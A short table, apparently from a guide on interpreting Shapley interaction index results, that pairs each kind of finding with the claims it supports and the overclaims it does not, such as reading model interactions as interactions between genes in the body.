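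| Result | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| SII of 0.12 for income and age | "In this prediction, the presence of income raises age's Shapley value by 0.12, relative to these background rows." | "Income and age amplify each other." |
| SII of −0.25 | "On average over coalitions, the joint effect is 0.25 lower than the sum of the separate effects." | "The two features carry the same information." |
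| SII of about 0 | "The second differences average about zero." | "The features don't interact." |
| 400 sampled second differences, all close to 0 | "We found no sizeable interaction in 400 random coalitions." | "The features don't interact in any coalition." |
| Nonzero SII | "The model combines these two inputs, possibly together with others." | "The model has an effect that belongs to this pair alone." |
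| Nonzero SII under conditional removal | "The model combines the inputs, or dependence in the data produces the score, or both." | "The model combines these two inputs." |
| Highest SII among pairs of genes | "This pair has the largest average interaction in this model's prediction for this person." | "These genes interact in the body." |
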